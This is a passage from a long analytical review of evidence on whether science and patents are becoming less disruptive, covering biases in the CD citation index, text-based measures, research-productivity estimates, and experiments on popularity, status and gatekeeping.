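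Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, restored citations to US patents from before 1976, which the original data had left out. One patent from 1980 had appeared to cite no earlier patents, though it cited 13, all granted between 1958 and 1974. The correction reduced the share of 1980 patents with no references from 38% to under 2%, and the average CD5 for that year from 0.39 to 0.09. Lorenz-Meyer (2024), in *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, reports a corrected average of 0.04 for 2005. Macher and colleagues calculate that the missing citations explain 88% of the fall in average CD5 between 1980 and 2010.

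They also moved the cutoff to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, a similarly steep decline appeared just after the new date and faded as patents cited fewer documents from before it. This is the most convincing evidence in the dispute because it shows that the error alone can produce a steep decline in whatever period a researcher chooses.

Park and colleagues defend their treatment of patents as standard practice. Researchers usually count only citations to granted US utility patents, the ordinary patents for inventions, because records of foreign patents and other documents are inconsistent. Of all the references the critics found in their 100 patents, only one met the 2023 study's criteria but was missing from its data. However, this defense does not justify the 1976 cutoff, because the patents it excludes are also granted US patents. Of the 100 patents checked by hand, 49 cited at least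 one patent from before 1976.

The corrected patent data also show why the zero-reference variable is not enough. Patents' CD5 still falls by about 0.16 with that variable, but by only about 0.05 between 1980 and 2005 once the missing references are restored. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the samples and methods differ, but incomplete reference lists probably explain much of the gap. A 1980 patent that kept one reference and lost twelve would not count as a zero-reference record, yet its score could be far too high. The remaining decline of 0.08 for papers could be inflated in the same way, although nobody can estimate by how much without restoring the papers' missing references.

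Missing citations can exaggerate the decline, but they can also hide part of it. After a change in US law, patents granted from late 2000 onward could cite published applications as well as granted patents, but the original data left out citations to applications. This made recent patents look more disruptive than they were. After correcting for both problems, Macher and colleagues found that average disruptiveness fell slightly between 1980 and 2016 and was fairly stable from 2005.

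They also found that the number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. It rose nearly twentyfold in information technology and more than fourfold in pharmaceuticals, but hardly changed for mechanical inventions. Park and colleagues had found that the number of highly disruptive patents stayed nearly constant. Truncating the data had produced many false positives in the early years. Only 15% of the 1980 patents that had scored above 0.75 still did so after the correction, and 25% turned out to be consolidating.

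However, highly disruptive patents could double in number and still become a smaller share of all patents, because the total more than doubled. In Macher and colleagues' data, the US granted an average of 118,000 patents a year from 1980 to 2010 and 277,000 a year from 2011 to 2016. Growth in the number of highly disruptive patents is evidence against a fixed limit on how many disruptive inventions can succeed at once, but not against a modest fall in average disruptiveness.

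Even the corrected data are incomplete, because they leave out citations that foreign patent offices record. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues, 2026) added these citations for inventions patented in the US and first published between 1990 and 2015. With US citation data alone, inventors from Japan, South Korea, China and every major European country appeared more disruptive than Americans. With the foreign citations included, Americans scored higher than the Europeans, and the Asian lead shrank substantially. The paper did not examine how the added citations affect the trend over time. If foreign inventors' share of US patents has grown, leaving out these citations would have raised recent scores the most, and including them could make the decline somewhat larger again.

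## Does citation inflation alone push the index down?

Even with complete records, the CD index could fall over time just because authors cite more papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that this explains the recorded decline. Citation inflation is growth in the total number of citations made each year, from more papers and longer reference lists. In Web of Science the total grows by about 5.1% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. Of that annual growth, 3.3 points come from more papers and 1.8 from longer lists. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s, though some of that increase may only reflect more complete records.

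### How longer lists lower the score

The focal paper in the earlier worked example had $F = 4$, $B = 3$ and $R = 3$, and scored 0.1. Suppose other authors in the field start writing longer reference lists, and ten more of them cite one of the focal paper's references. $R$ rises from 3 to 13:

$$CD = \frac{4 - 3}{4 + 3 + 13} = 0.05$$

Now suppose one of the four papers that cited only the focal paper also has a longer list, and adds one of the focal paper's references to it. That paper moves from $F$ to $B$:

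$$CD = \frac{3 - 4}{3 + 4 + 13} = -0.05$$

The focal paper has gone from slightly disruptive to slightly consolidating, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

A larger $R$ can only pull a score toward 0, while moving papers from $F$ to $B$ can push it below 0.

A single highly cited reference can be enough to produce the first effect. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) compares two hypothetical papers that differ only in how often later authors cite one of their references. The paper scores 0.69 on the index if that reference is cited at a rate typical of the 1980s, and 0.45 if the rate is typical of the 2000s.

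The second effect can come from chance alone. Suppose each later paper that cites the focal paper has an independent 3% chance of also citing each of the focal paper's references. If the focal paper has 10 references, about 26% of those later papers will cite at least one. If it has 30, about 60% will, so $B$ will usually exceed $F$ and the score will be negative. Petersen and colleagues add that authors now cite themselves more and can follow links from one paper to the next, both of which also increase $B$.

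The number of papers published largely cancels out of the index, although The Economist summarizes the argument by saying that the more work is published, the more there is to cite. Petersen and colleagues reason that $R$ grows with both the number of papers and the length of their reference lists, while $F + B$ grows only with the number of papers, because a later paper can cite the focal paper just once. The ratio $R/(F+B)$, which determines how far the score shrinks, therefore grows with the length of the lists. Their reasoning is a little loose, since a field with twice as many papers also has twice as many competing for citations, but this competition affects the focal paper and its references alike, so the number of papers still cancels.

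### A simulation with no innovation in it

Petersen and colleagues tested the argument on simulated citation networks that grow for 150 simulated years. Each new paper cites an earlier one, with a higher chance for papers that are recent or already well cited, and then cites some of the works in that earlier paper's reference list. This repeats until the new paper's reference list is full. All papers from the same year have reference lists of the same length. The simulation has no authors, topics or differences in quality, so no paper can make another obsolete.

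The number of papers grows by 3.3% a year in every version, and only the reference lists differ:

| Length of reference lists | Average CD5 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 25 | Rises slowly |
| Starts at 5 and grows 1.8% a year | Falls about as much as in the 2023 *Nature* study |
| Grows until year 92, then stays at 25 | Falls, then rises slowly |
| Grows until year 108, then stays at 34 | Falls, then rises |

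The last two versions are the cleanest test, because each has the same history as the second until the reference lists stop growing. They show that longer lists can lower the index with no change in innovation, and that more papers alone do not. The variant without $R$ also falls in the simulation when lists grow, which weakens Park and colleagues' recommendation of it as a way around rising citation totals.

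In their simulation, Petersen and colleagues raised the share of citations made by following links from paper to paper, and index scores rose slightly. They attribute the rise to many of those citations falling outside the five-year window.

Petersen and colleagues compared their simulated decline with the published one and took their growth rates from real data, so the objection in Wu and colleagues' inventory that the simulation is not compared with real trends is only partly fair. A bigger problem is that the simulation matches the decline too well. It has no missing records, yet accounting for zero-reference records removes 63 to 80% of the original decline for papers. If longer reference lists produced the whole decline, missing records could not account for any of it. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but not of how large it is.

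### How large is the effect in real papers?

In 2011 the journal *PNAS* introduced a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Petersen and colleagues compared the two formats using 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015. Articles in both formats had similar numbers of citations and authors, but the longer ones averaged 57 references and the ordinary ones 41. The longer articles' index scores were slightly closer to 0, and the difference in references accounted for all of the gap. Authors chose the format, so the longer papers may have differed in other ways, but the journal reviewed both the same way.

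The effect was small. Doubling the number of references moved a score about 0.003 closer to 0. The effect should be larger for papers with short reference lists, because adding 5 references to a list of 5 changes the score far more than adding 5 to a list of 50. In a separate analysis of 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, Petersen and colleagues estimated that going from 5 references to 50 lowered CD5 by about 0.06.

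By that estimate, growth from 9 references to 23, which is about 40% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, would lower the average score by roughly 0.024. The decline that remained in Web of Science after accounting for zero-reference records was 0.082. Park and colleagues' own regression provides another estimate. When they added each paper's score in the shuffled networks, which mostly tracks the growth of $R$, the remaining decline shrank by 0.038, to 0.044.

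By these estimates, citation inflation explains about 30% to 46% of the decline that the zero-reference records don't explain. Both figures are imprecise, because the first applies a result from 1990 to 2009 to a longer period, and the regression behind the 0.082 had already adjusted for the number of references, though only linearly. But both suggest that citation inflation alone is too weak to produce the whole decline.

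### The flat trend since 1995

Petersen and colleagues also looked for a decline in the index across 7.8 million SciSciNet papers published between 1995 and 2015 in the 1,000 journals with the most articles. They kept only papers with 10 to 200 references, 1 to 25 authors and 1 to 1,000 citations within five years. Their regression compared papers within the same journal and adjusted for the numbers of references, citations and authors, allowing each to have a nonlinear effect.

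After these adjustments, average CD5 changed by only 0.00045, or 6% of a standard deviation, over the whole period. It rose slightly from about 2006.

Wu and colleagues reply that the period begins after the steepest part of the decline, which larger studies place between 1945 and 1990. They are right, so the regression can't show whether science became less disruptive in the 1950s or 1960s. But it does conflict with claims about recent decades. Park and colleagues' estimates with the zero-reference variable imply a fall of 0.03 between 1980 and 2010. At a steady pace, about half of that fall would have come after 1995, but Petersen and colleagues found almost none.

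Wu and colleagues also object that the exclusions may remove disruptive work. The upper limit on citations hardly affects the average, because so few papers receive more than 1,000 citations in five years. The minimum of 10 references is a more serious problem. Watson and Crick's DNA paper had only 6, so a similar paper from 2000 would have been excluded. However, missing data also distorts scores most for papers with few recorded references. Petersen and colleagues' rule removes both genuine and false breakthroughs, so the flat trend applies only to papers with ordinary reference lists.

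The third reply, *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025), covers the earlier decades. It defines a paper's "knowledge independence" as the share of its references that cite nothing else on its reference list, minus the share that do. If two of a paper's five references cite others on the list, its independence is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2. In Web of Science papers from 1955 to 2017, average independence fell in every discipline. Papers with low independence were also less disruptive, and independence predicted disruption about ten times as strongly as the number of references did.

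According to Wu and colleagues, the study dealt with zero-reference records, checked for citation inflation, and still found a decline in disruption. This is the most relevant of the three replies because it covers the years when the index fell fastest. But the explanation based on independence is weakened by the fact that longer reference lists tend to lower independence too, since each added reference is another work that the others might cite. Yu and colleagues' regression also compares papers from the same year, so it shows which papers score low but not why the average fell.

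The independence of a paper's references may also affect the index without affecting ideas. If the references all cite one another, a later author who finds one will easily find the rest, and is more likely to cite some of them alongside the paper. That would increase $B$ even if the paper's own contribution were completely new.

### What this means for large fields

Chu and Evans found that large fields publish a much smaller share of disruptive papers, and citation inflation could produce some of that difference. Large fields make more citations in total. The simulation suggests that the extra citations don't lower the index if they are spread over proportionally more papers, but in real fields they are not. In electrical engineering, the top papers rose from about 17 citations a year to about 140 as the field grew tenfold.

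Suppose a new paper has $F = 10$ and $B = 5$, and one of its references is a top paper. Over five years, 17 citations a year would make $R$ about 85, and 140 a year would make it about 700:

$$\frac{10 - 5}{10 + 5 + 85} = 0.05 \qquad\qquad \frac{10 - 5}{10 + 5 + 700} = 0.007$$

The score falls by a factor of seven even though readers of the paper treat the paper the same way in both fields. This could explain much of Chu and Evans's finding that fewer papers in large fields rank among the most disruptive 5%, because that ranking depends on the size of the score.

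Their other result, the fall in the share of papers scoring above 0, does not depend on $R$, but longer reference lists could still affect it by moving papers from $F$ to $B$. The concentration of citations could do the same. If most authors in a large field cite the same few famous papers, a new paper and the papers that cite it will often share a famous reference, which puts the citing papers in $B$. The fall would then be a real consequence of crowding, but it would add no evidence beyond the finding that citations go to the canon.

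Petersen and colleagues point out that in the 2023 *Nature* study, fields with more papers, such as the life sciences, had lower average scores than the social sciences in any given year. They consider this consistent with citation inflation, but Chu and Evans's theory also predicts it. Comparing large and small fields whose papers have equally long reference lists and equally famous references would help separate the two explanations.

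The bias does not affect Chu and Evans's other results, because none of them uses the index. These results are the growing share of citations that goes to the top papers, the steadier rankings, the lower odds that a new paper reaches the top, and how quickly successful papers get there. Rising citation counts do affect some of these results in a different way, by reducing the role of luck.

### Why corrections can hide a real decline

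In 2023, Park and colleagues tried to correct for citation inflation by subtracting from $R$ either the paper's own number of references or the average for its field and year. Petersen and colleagues show that this accomplishes very little. For a paper with 30 references and an $R$ of 3,000, it lowers $R$ by 1%.

Other corrections are too strong. One is to rank each paper against others from the same year. The average percentile is then about 50 every year, so no trend can appear. Another is to subtract the year's average from each paper's score and divide by the year's standard deviation. Suppose three papers from 1950 score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three from 2010 score 0, 0.1 and 0.5. After subtracting each year's average, both sets become -0.2, -0.1 and 0.3. The decline disappears whether it was caused by longer reference lists or by scientists becoming less disruptive.

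Petersen and colleagues standardized scores in this way by journal and year, but only to compare teams of different sizes, which is a sensible use of the method. Wu and colleagues describe another team's rescaled index, which stayed flat for 300,000 physics papers from 1980 to 2010 while the original index fell. They call the rescaled index "flat by design" and rightly say that it can't be evidence against a decline.

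Petersen and colleagues recommend that any measure used to compare periods have a stable distribution over time. In their simulation, the distribution of scores became stable once reference lists stopped growing, and they suggested rescaling real scores to match such a distribution. But this assumes that real disruptiveness is also stable, which is what the measure is supposed to test.

A better correction would use something other than the scores themselves. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (Bentley, Borycz and colleagues, 2023) weights the index to account for growth in publications and citations. The weighted index has stayed close to its neutral value for the last fifty years and has risen modestly since 2000. It can still show a decline, since Wu and colleagues report that it fell steeply between 1930 and 1950. But if the number of papers mostly cancels out of the original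 index, a weight that includes that number may overcorrect and make recent science look more disruptive than it is.

Researchers could also randomly shorten every reference list to the same length before computing the scores. This would not force the average to stay level, but it would delete far more references from recent papers than from old ones. Some of the deleted references would be works the recent papers built on, so the recent papers' scores would be too high.

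## Evidence that does not depend on citations

If innovation has slowed, the slowdown should also appear in records other than citations, such as the wording of papers and patents, the resources needed for progress, and expert opinion. These records have their own faults, but missing references and longer reference lists can't distort them. Most are evidence only about the pace of innovation. Turnover in a field's central concepts comes closest to measuring entrenchment.

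### Turnover in core concepts

Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, took noun phrases from the abstracts of 2.6 million papers in physics (1965 to 2016) and the social sciences (1992 to 2016). For each subfield and year, they linked two phrases whenever the same abstract contained both. An algorithm then looked for cores, which are groups of concepts with many links to one another and to the concepts around them. "Vaccination" is a core concept, while "diastolic blood pressure" is more specialized and belongs to the periphery. They defined churn as the share of this year's core concepts that were not in the core last year:

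$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{\text{core concepts in both years}}{\text{core concepts this year}}$$

If a core has 200 concepts this year and 150 of them were there last year, churn is 0.25.

Churn fell in every group of subfields. Wu and colleagues put the fall at about 16 to 17% in the 2024 journal version, while the 2022 preprint gave 16 to 32% for physics and 18 to 33% for the social sciences. The preprint's percentages compare only the first year with the last, so an unusual value in either year could change them a lot. Cores also shrank by 16 to 30% relative to the total number of concepts, as fields added specialized concepts around them.

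This resembles entrenchment, since more of the same ideas stay at the center from year to year. But chance affects churn much as it affects citation rankings. A phrase that appears in 0.5% of abstracts will turn up in about 5 of 1,000 abstracts and 50 of 10,000, and the larger count varies less relative to its size. Phrases will therefore enter and leave the core less often as a field publishes more, even if its interests change just as quickly. Kedrick and colleagues compared their cores with those of random networks of similar size, which helps to show that the cores are real but not how much of the churn is due to chance.

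Their choice of phrases may also lower the measured churn in recent years. They kept phrases that appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of abstracts, which left 1,557 concepts for physics. If they applied this rule to the whole period at once, as the single total suggests, a physics concept needed to appear in about 580 abstracts to qualify. A concept that first appeared in 1970 had 46 years to reach that number, while one from 2012 had four. Many of the newest concepts would therefore be missing from the years in which churn seems lowest.

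A field can also keep the same central concepts while its ideas change. Medical researchers could keep "vaccination" at the center of their field for a century while replacing every theory of how vaccines work. The study also tracks change over time but doesn't test whether larger fields have less churn, so it offers little support for the claim about size.

In Johndrow's Carnegie Mellon University article, *Networks of Concepts Demonstrate How Scientific Knowledge Grows*, Kedrick connects the growing stability of core concepts with the decline in disruptive innovation. The study found that papers were more disruptive in subfields and years with more churn, but it measured disruptiveness with the CD index, so this part of the evidence depends on citations.

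A related study, *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), shows why a random baseline matters. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues searched 34 million papers for those that open a "knowledge gap", a ring of linked concepts with no links across the middle. Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper, which used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical routing problem, joined two topics that had been connected only through a chain of others, closing the chain into a ring. Two years later, other researchers filled the gap by linking DNA computing to a topic on the far side of the ring.

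The share of papers that open gaps rose from 1900 to 1930 and then fell steadily until 2020. It rose and fell in the same way when the researchers shuffled the concepts among papers at random. Growth in the number of papers and links may therefore produce much of the trend by itself, so the decline may not be another sign of slowing innovation. Fast-moving fields such as medicine and computer science open many gaps, but the papers that do so are a small share of their large output.

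### Are papers repeating one another?

*More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) deals with growth more simply, by comparing each paper with a sample of fixed size. In each of eight fields, the study compared the full texts of 300 papers a year from 2015 to 2025 with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. A language model converted 160-word passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Two passages matched if their meanings were very close and they shared at least six distinctive terms, but not if they shared five consecutive words, which would suggest copying.

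From 2015 to 2020, matching passages made up a stable 0.43% of the average paper's text. The share then rose to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one match. A second database, Europe PMC, showed a proportionally smaller rise, from 1.6% to 3.0%. Using a language model, the researchers identified 155 matches that made essentially the same scientific point in the six years to 2020, and 139 in 2025 alone.

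AI writing tools are a plausible cause of much of the increase, although the best estimate for its start is 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The years before the increase are more relevant to the older debate, because worldwide output was growing quickly yet papers were not becoming noticeably more alike. This is evidence against a strong effect of growth on repetition, but not against a weak one. As the literature grows, a fixed sample covers a smaller part of it and is less likely to include the papers most similar to a given one, so a constant rate of matches could hide a slow rise in repetition. The researchers also sampled the papers that ranked highest in searches for terms such as "psychology", which may not be typical of their fields.

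The study has little bearing on whether old, famous papers are keeping their place, because the repetition is mostly between recent papers that don't cite each other. Matched pairs rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but those in which one paper cited the other rose only from 27 to 36.

### The changing vocabulary of patents

Bowen, Frésard and Hoberg (2019), in *Technological Disruptive Potential and the Evolution of IPOs and Sell-Outs*, measured innovation by how quickly the words in a patent were spreading. Their data cover 6.6 million US patents with application dates from 1930 to 2010. Each word gets a yearly score:

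$$D = \frac{\text{uses this year} - \text{uses last year}}{\text{uses this year} + \text{uses last year}}$$

A patent's "disruptive potential" is the average score of its words, multiplied by 100. If a word goes from 100 uses to 300, it scores (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. If that word makes up 4% of a patent's text and no other word in it has changed in use, the patent scores 2. The average patent scores 1.64.

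The measure passes a reasonable test. Among 101 patents that other researchers had listed as important, the median ranked in the 81st percentile. On this measure, average disruptive potential doubled between 1930 and about 1950, then fell to roughly a quarter of that peak by 2010, with temporary rises for computers, genetics and the internet. The 2010 level was therefore about half the 1930 level.

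But the formula counts total uses, so it also reflects how fast the whole body of patent text is growing. If every word's use grows by 4% a year, the average patent scores 1.96, even if patents are worded exactly as before. If growth slows to 1%, the average drops to 0.50, also a fall to a quarter. Real growth was less regular than this, but a burst of patenting after the Second World War could have raised the 1950 peak. The data also leave out patents that were still pending in 2013, which would make word use seem to fall in the last few years before 2010.

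Most of the decline came from words that had been in use for at least ten years. The part of the measure based on newer words was stable until the 1980s, rose slightly in the 1990s and fell after 2000. So inventors kept introducing new vocabulary for most of the period, while sudden surges in older vocabulary became weaker. Another version of the study, Frésard, Bowen and Hoberg's *Rapidly Evolving Technologies and Startup Exits* (2019), describes high-scoring patents as innovation in "rapidly evolving" areas. This term is more accurate than "disruption", because a word can spread quickly without the technology behind it replacing anything.

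A different text measure gives a different trend. In 2025 Alex Yang compared the CD index with a text-based index of breakthroughs for over 6 million US patents from 1980 to 2017. According to Wu and colleagues, the CD index fell steadily, while the text index rose and fell with the economy. Both indexes cover the same inventions, so if patents had steadily become less innovative, both should probably have fallen. Missing citations to patents from before 1976 can produce a steady fall in the CD index during this period, so the text index may be the better guide. But breakthroughs are not the same as disruption, since inventions could remain important while replacing less of what came before.

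The link between citations and originality may also be weakening for papers. *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain* (Culbert, Kenett and Mayr, 2025) scored 51,200 titles and abstracts with a measure from creativity research of how far apart the ideas in a text are. The correlation between this score and citation counts weakened over time. A change in citations is therefore an unreliable sign of a change in originality, even when the citation records are complete.

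### The rising cost of progress

Economists have approached the question by comparing the results of research with the effort behind them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{rate of growth}}{\text{number of researchers}}$$

Their best-known example is the computer chip. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Sustaining that rate took many times more researchers than in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell sharply. They found that it also fell in farming and medicine.

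The main objection is that Bloom and his coauthors treat every doubling of the number of transistors as the same amount of progress. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. If each added transistor counted equally instead, the second doubling would be a million times larger, and research productivity would have soared. Doublings are a natural measure for an economist who wants to know whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady economic growth, but a less natural measure of new ideas, because the second doubling may not have taken the same number of ideas as the first.

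Even if research productivity in chip-making has fallen, an excess of papers to read is an unlikely cause, because a chip manufacturer has strong reasons to adopt any method that works, whether or not it comes from a famous paper. The example fits better with the idea that the easier discoveries came first, or with the burden of knowledge, and it is evidence about the pace and cost of innovation rather than the entrenchment of established papers.

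### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Experts can judge the importance of a discovery directly. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields and say which was more important. Physicists tended to rate discoveries from the early twentieth century above later ones. Ratings in chemistry and medicine changed little across the decades. Since science had grown enormously over that period, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each major discovery now takes far more people and money.

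Hindsight is the most serious problem with this method. Quantum mechanics has had a century to prove useful, and every physicist learns it as a student, while the importance of a discovery from the 1980s may still be growing. The Nobel Prizes also leave out most fields that have appeared since the prizes began, including computer science. If talented people moved from physics into new fields, physics could decline even if science as a whole did not.

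The survey doesn't distinguish entrenchment from a real decline in discoveries, because old work's place in the canon may shape scientists' opinions of it. A physicist who ranks a discovery from the 1920s first may have good reasons, or may be repeating what they learned from textbooks. In a fairer test, experts would judge discoveries soon after publication, using the same standard over several decades, but nobody can now do this for the 1920s.

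### What 105 studies add up to

Wu and colleagues argue that the decline in disruptiveness can't be an artifact of citation data, because studies with very different methods also find it. But their inventory of these studies, which shares three authors with the 2023 *Nature* study, relied mainly on a search for works that cite any of four papers, all of which report a decline. That search would miss a study that measured innovation differently and cited none of the four. They also excluded research on novelty and originality, although they say that many of those studies show similar declines.

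The inventory counts every study equally, whether the work is careful or careless and whether the decline is large or tiny. Three entries come from the same team and cover 41 million papers from the same years. Another reports that the average disruption score of US court cases fell from 0.807 in 1800 to 0.003 in 2000. The first cases in a database have few earlier cases to cite, so their high scores probably have the same cause as those of records with no references. Some entries only imply a decline. One study found that very large teams tend to build on earlier work, and Wu and colleagues infer a decline from the growing number of such teams. The entry for Holst and colleagues' critique reports that a significant decline remained after correction but omits how much smaller it was.

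Besides the studies that share SciSciNet or the Microsoft Academic Graph, nine more used OpenAlex, which grew out of the Microsoft Academic Graph. When these studies agree, it is partly because they used the same records.

The ten studies that the inventory highlights for using evidence other than citations should be its strongest part. Two of them, including the one by Bowen and colleagues, analyze patents. Another links slower population growth to a fall in the rate at which new firms replace old ones. The table shows the other seven, two of which concern the same collection of prints.

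| Subject | Data | Disruption over time |
|---|---|---|
| A family of optimization algorithms | Papers, 2009–2022 | Fell |
| Leading US firms | Company records up to 2017 | Rivals displaced them more often until the late 1990s, then less often |
| Cars | 4,114 models, 2014–2023 | Fell |
| Mobile devices | 12,554 products, 1994–2023 | Highest for each company's first products |
| Forró, a style of Brazilian music | 27,352 songs, 1945–2016 | Highest between 1960 and 1970 |
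| Japanese woodblock prints | 11,000 images | Fell overall, but stable within schools of artists |

Only the first row concerns science, and that study used citations as well as text. A decline in the originality of woodblock prints, for example, is very weak evidence about physics or biology. The record of leading firms conflicts with the claim of a steady decline, because firms were losing their positions more often in the 1980s and 1990s, when the CD index for patents was falling. The studies of cars and mobile devices replace citations with links between similar products. The earliest products in each collection have no predecessors to link to, so they may score high for the same reason as papers without references.

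The inventory includes text-based studies of the scientific literature elsewhere, such as the one on core concepts. But its discussion cites Yang's comparison only as another patent study that shows a decline. The inventory mentions the text index's cycles in the table entry, but not in its summary of evidence without citations or its list of exceptions.

The exceptions include several subjects outside AI research. Vaughn and colleagues found that papers on fetal surgery became more disruptive between 1975 and 2021. In economics, Xiaogang Wu's team found that papers using machine learning were more disruptive than other papers, and that the gap widened after 2010. A thesis by B. H. P. van Zutphen reports that the earlier decline in marketing research has reversed.

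Wu and colleagues take such exceptions as a sign that the general decline is real, since a measurement error should affect every field alike. But the same error can be large in one field and small in another, because fields differ in how complete their records are and in how quickly their reference lists have grown. New methods can also raise scores by themselves. An economist who borrows a technique from computer science will cite the computer science papers behind it, but later economists may cite only the paper that brought the technique into economics. The CD index would then count that paper as disruptive, even if it replaced no earlier work in either field.

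## Experiments and natural experiments on attention, status and gatekeeping

Citation records show which papers attract attention, but not how the same papers would have done if readers hadn't known they were popular or who wrote them. To find out, researchers need a change that affects some papers or scientists but not other, similar ones. They have made such changes in experiments and have studied natural experiments, in which the change came from a prize, a strike or a death. None of the studies below varied the size of a field, so they test parts of Chu and Evans's explanation but not their main claim.

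### Popularity in a music market

The clearest test of cumulative advantage used pop songs. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, most of them Americans under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

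Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently. Success was also less predictable, because a song could do well in one world and badly in another. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first site listed the songs in random order, while the second listed the most downloaded songs first, which made success more unequal and less predictable. The comparison is imperfect because the two sites also attracted different audiences. Women made up 36% of visitors to the first site and 74% of visitors to the second. Search engines that put highly cited papers first could similarly make success in science more unequal and less predictable.

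The experiment controls for chance better than most citation studies do. On the first site, the average song had only about 17 downloads per world, so some songs would have looked more popular than others by chance. Salganik and colleagues therefore compared the worlds with random halves of the independent visitors, each about the size of one world. Chance affected the worlds and the halves about equally, so the extra inequality in the worlds must have come from seeing the download counts.

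Salganik and Watts (2008) later tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they reversed the popularity ranking partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. Most songs then moved toward their false positions, but the very best eventually recovered. An undeserved reputation can therefore last, though perhaps not when the competitors are much better.

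Choosing a song is very different from choosing a reference. A visitor could judge a song in a few minutes and lost nothing by downloading a bad one, while a scientist may spend months relying on a paper's results. No songs were added during the experiment, so it can't show whether new songs displace established favorites. Salganik and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that popularity would have mattered more with a longer list of songs, which would fit the theory of overloaded readers.

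### Status and publicity

Merton's Matthew effect implies that a paper should gain citations when its author becomes more famous, even though the paper is unchanged. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested this with biologists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a major honor that also brings a large research budget. The money can improve a scientist's later work but not papers already in print. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched 3,636 papers that the investigators had published before their appointment with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair came out in the same journal and year and had nearly the same number of citations before the appointment.

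The appointment had little effect on average. Papers published two or more years before it showed no clear gain, but those published the year before received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the control papers, which averaged 68. That increase would move a typical paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

Even this gain may not be entirely due to status. A paper published the year before has a very short citation history, so the matching is weakest for the papers that show the largest effect. The expert committee that chose the investigators may also have recognized which recent papers were about to become important.

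The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and was concentrated among papers on newer topics. Readers apparently rely on an author's status when they have little else to go on, as Merton expected them to do when they have too much to read. Here status helped new ideas, and younger and less eminent scientists gained the most from the appointment. The Matthew effect can therefore help newcomers challenge a canon, though it can also protect the canon from them.

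Status can also affect what people choose to read. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang describe a natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack on proposals for internet standards. People were less likely to download a proposal when "et al." hid a well-known author's name than when it hid an unknown author's name.

Publicity has a similar effect. During a strike in 1978, reporters at *The New York Times* kept writing about new medical studies, but the newspaper did not print their articles. Phillips and colleagues used the strike to separate the effect of publicity from the reporters' skill at choosing important studies. They estimated that printed coverage raised a study's first-year citations by 73%.

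Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested the effect of publicity with a randomized trial. They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics missing from Wikipedia, and uploaded a random half in January 2015. The new articles, or the longer pages that absorbed them, averaged over 4,400 views a month. Over the following months, the wording of chemistry papers moved closer to that of the uploaded articles than to that of the articles held back. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. The change was clearer in introductions than in descriptions of methods, so Wikipedia may have affected how chemists explained their work more than how they did it.

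The trial also tested whether being cited on Wikipedia brings a paper more citations. Papers cited in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than those cited in articles that were not uploaded. This figure is much less certain than the change in wording, because it comes from only 107 papers and a simpler regression found no statistically significant difference. A few highly cited papers in one group could have produced much of the gap. A second set of articles, on econometrics, had too few readers to resolve the question.

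### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Established scientists may also discourage others from entering their field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent biomedical researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used software that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers closely related to each scientist's recent work, and treated each group of papers as a subfield. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones in which the leading scientist was still alive.

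Papers by the dead scientist's coauthors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. Within five years, the additional papers had made up for the lost ones. The rise followed both sudden deaths and deaths after long illnesses, so it probably doesn't reflect a gradual decline in the scientist's activity before death.

The increase was greatest among papers that later became highly cited:

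| Eventual citation rank among biomedical papers from the same year | Change in papers by people who had not worked with the scientist |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | -3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

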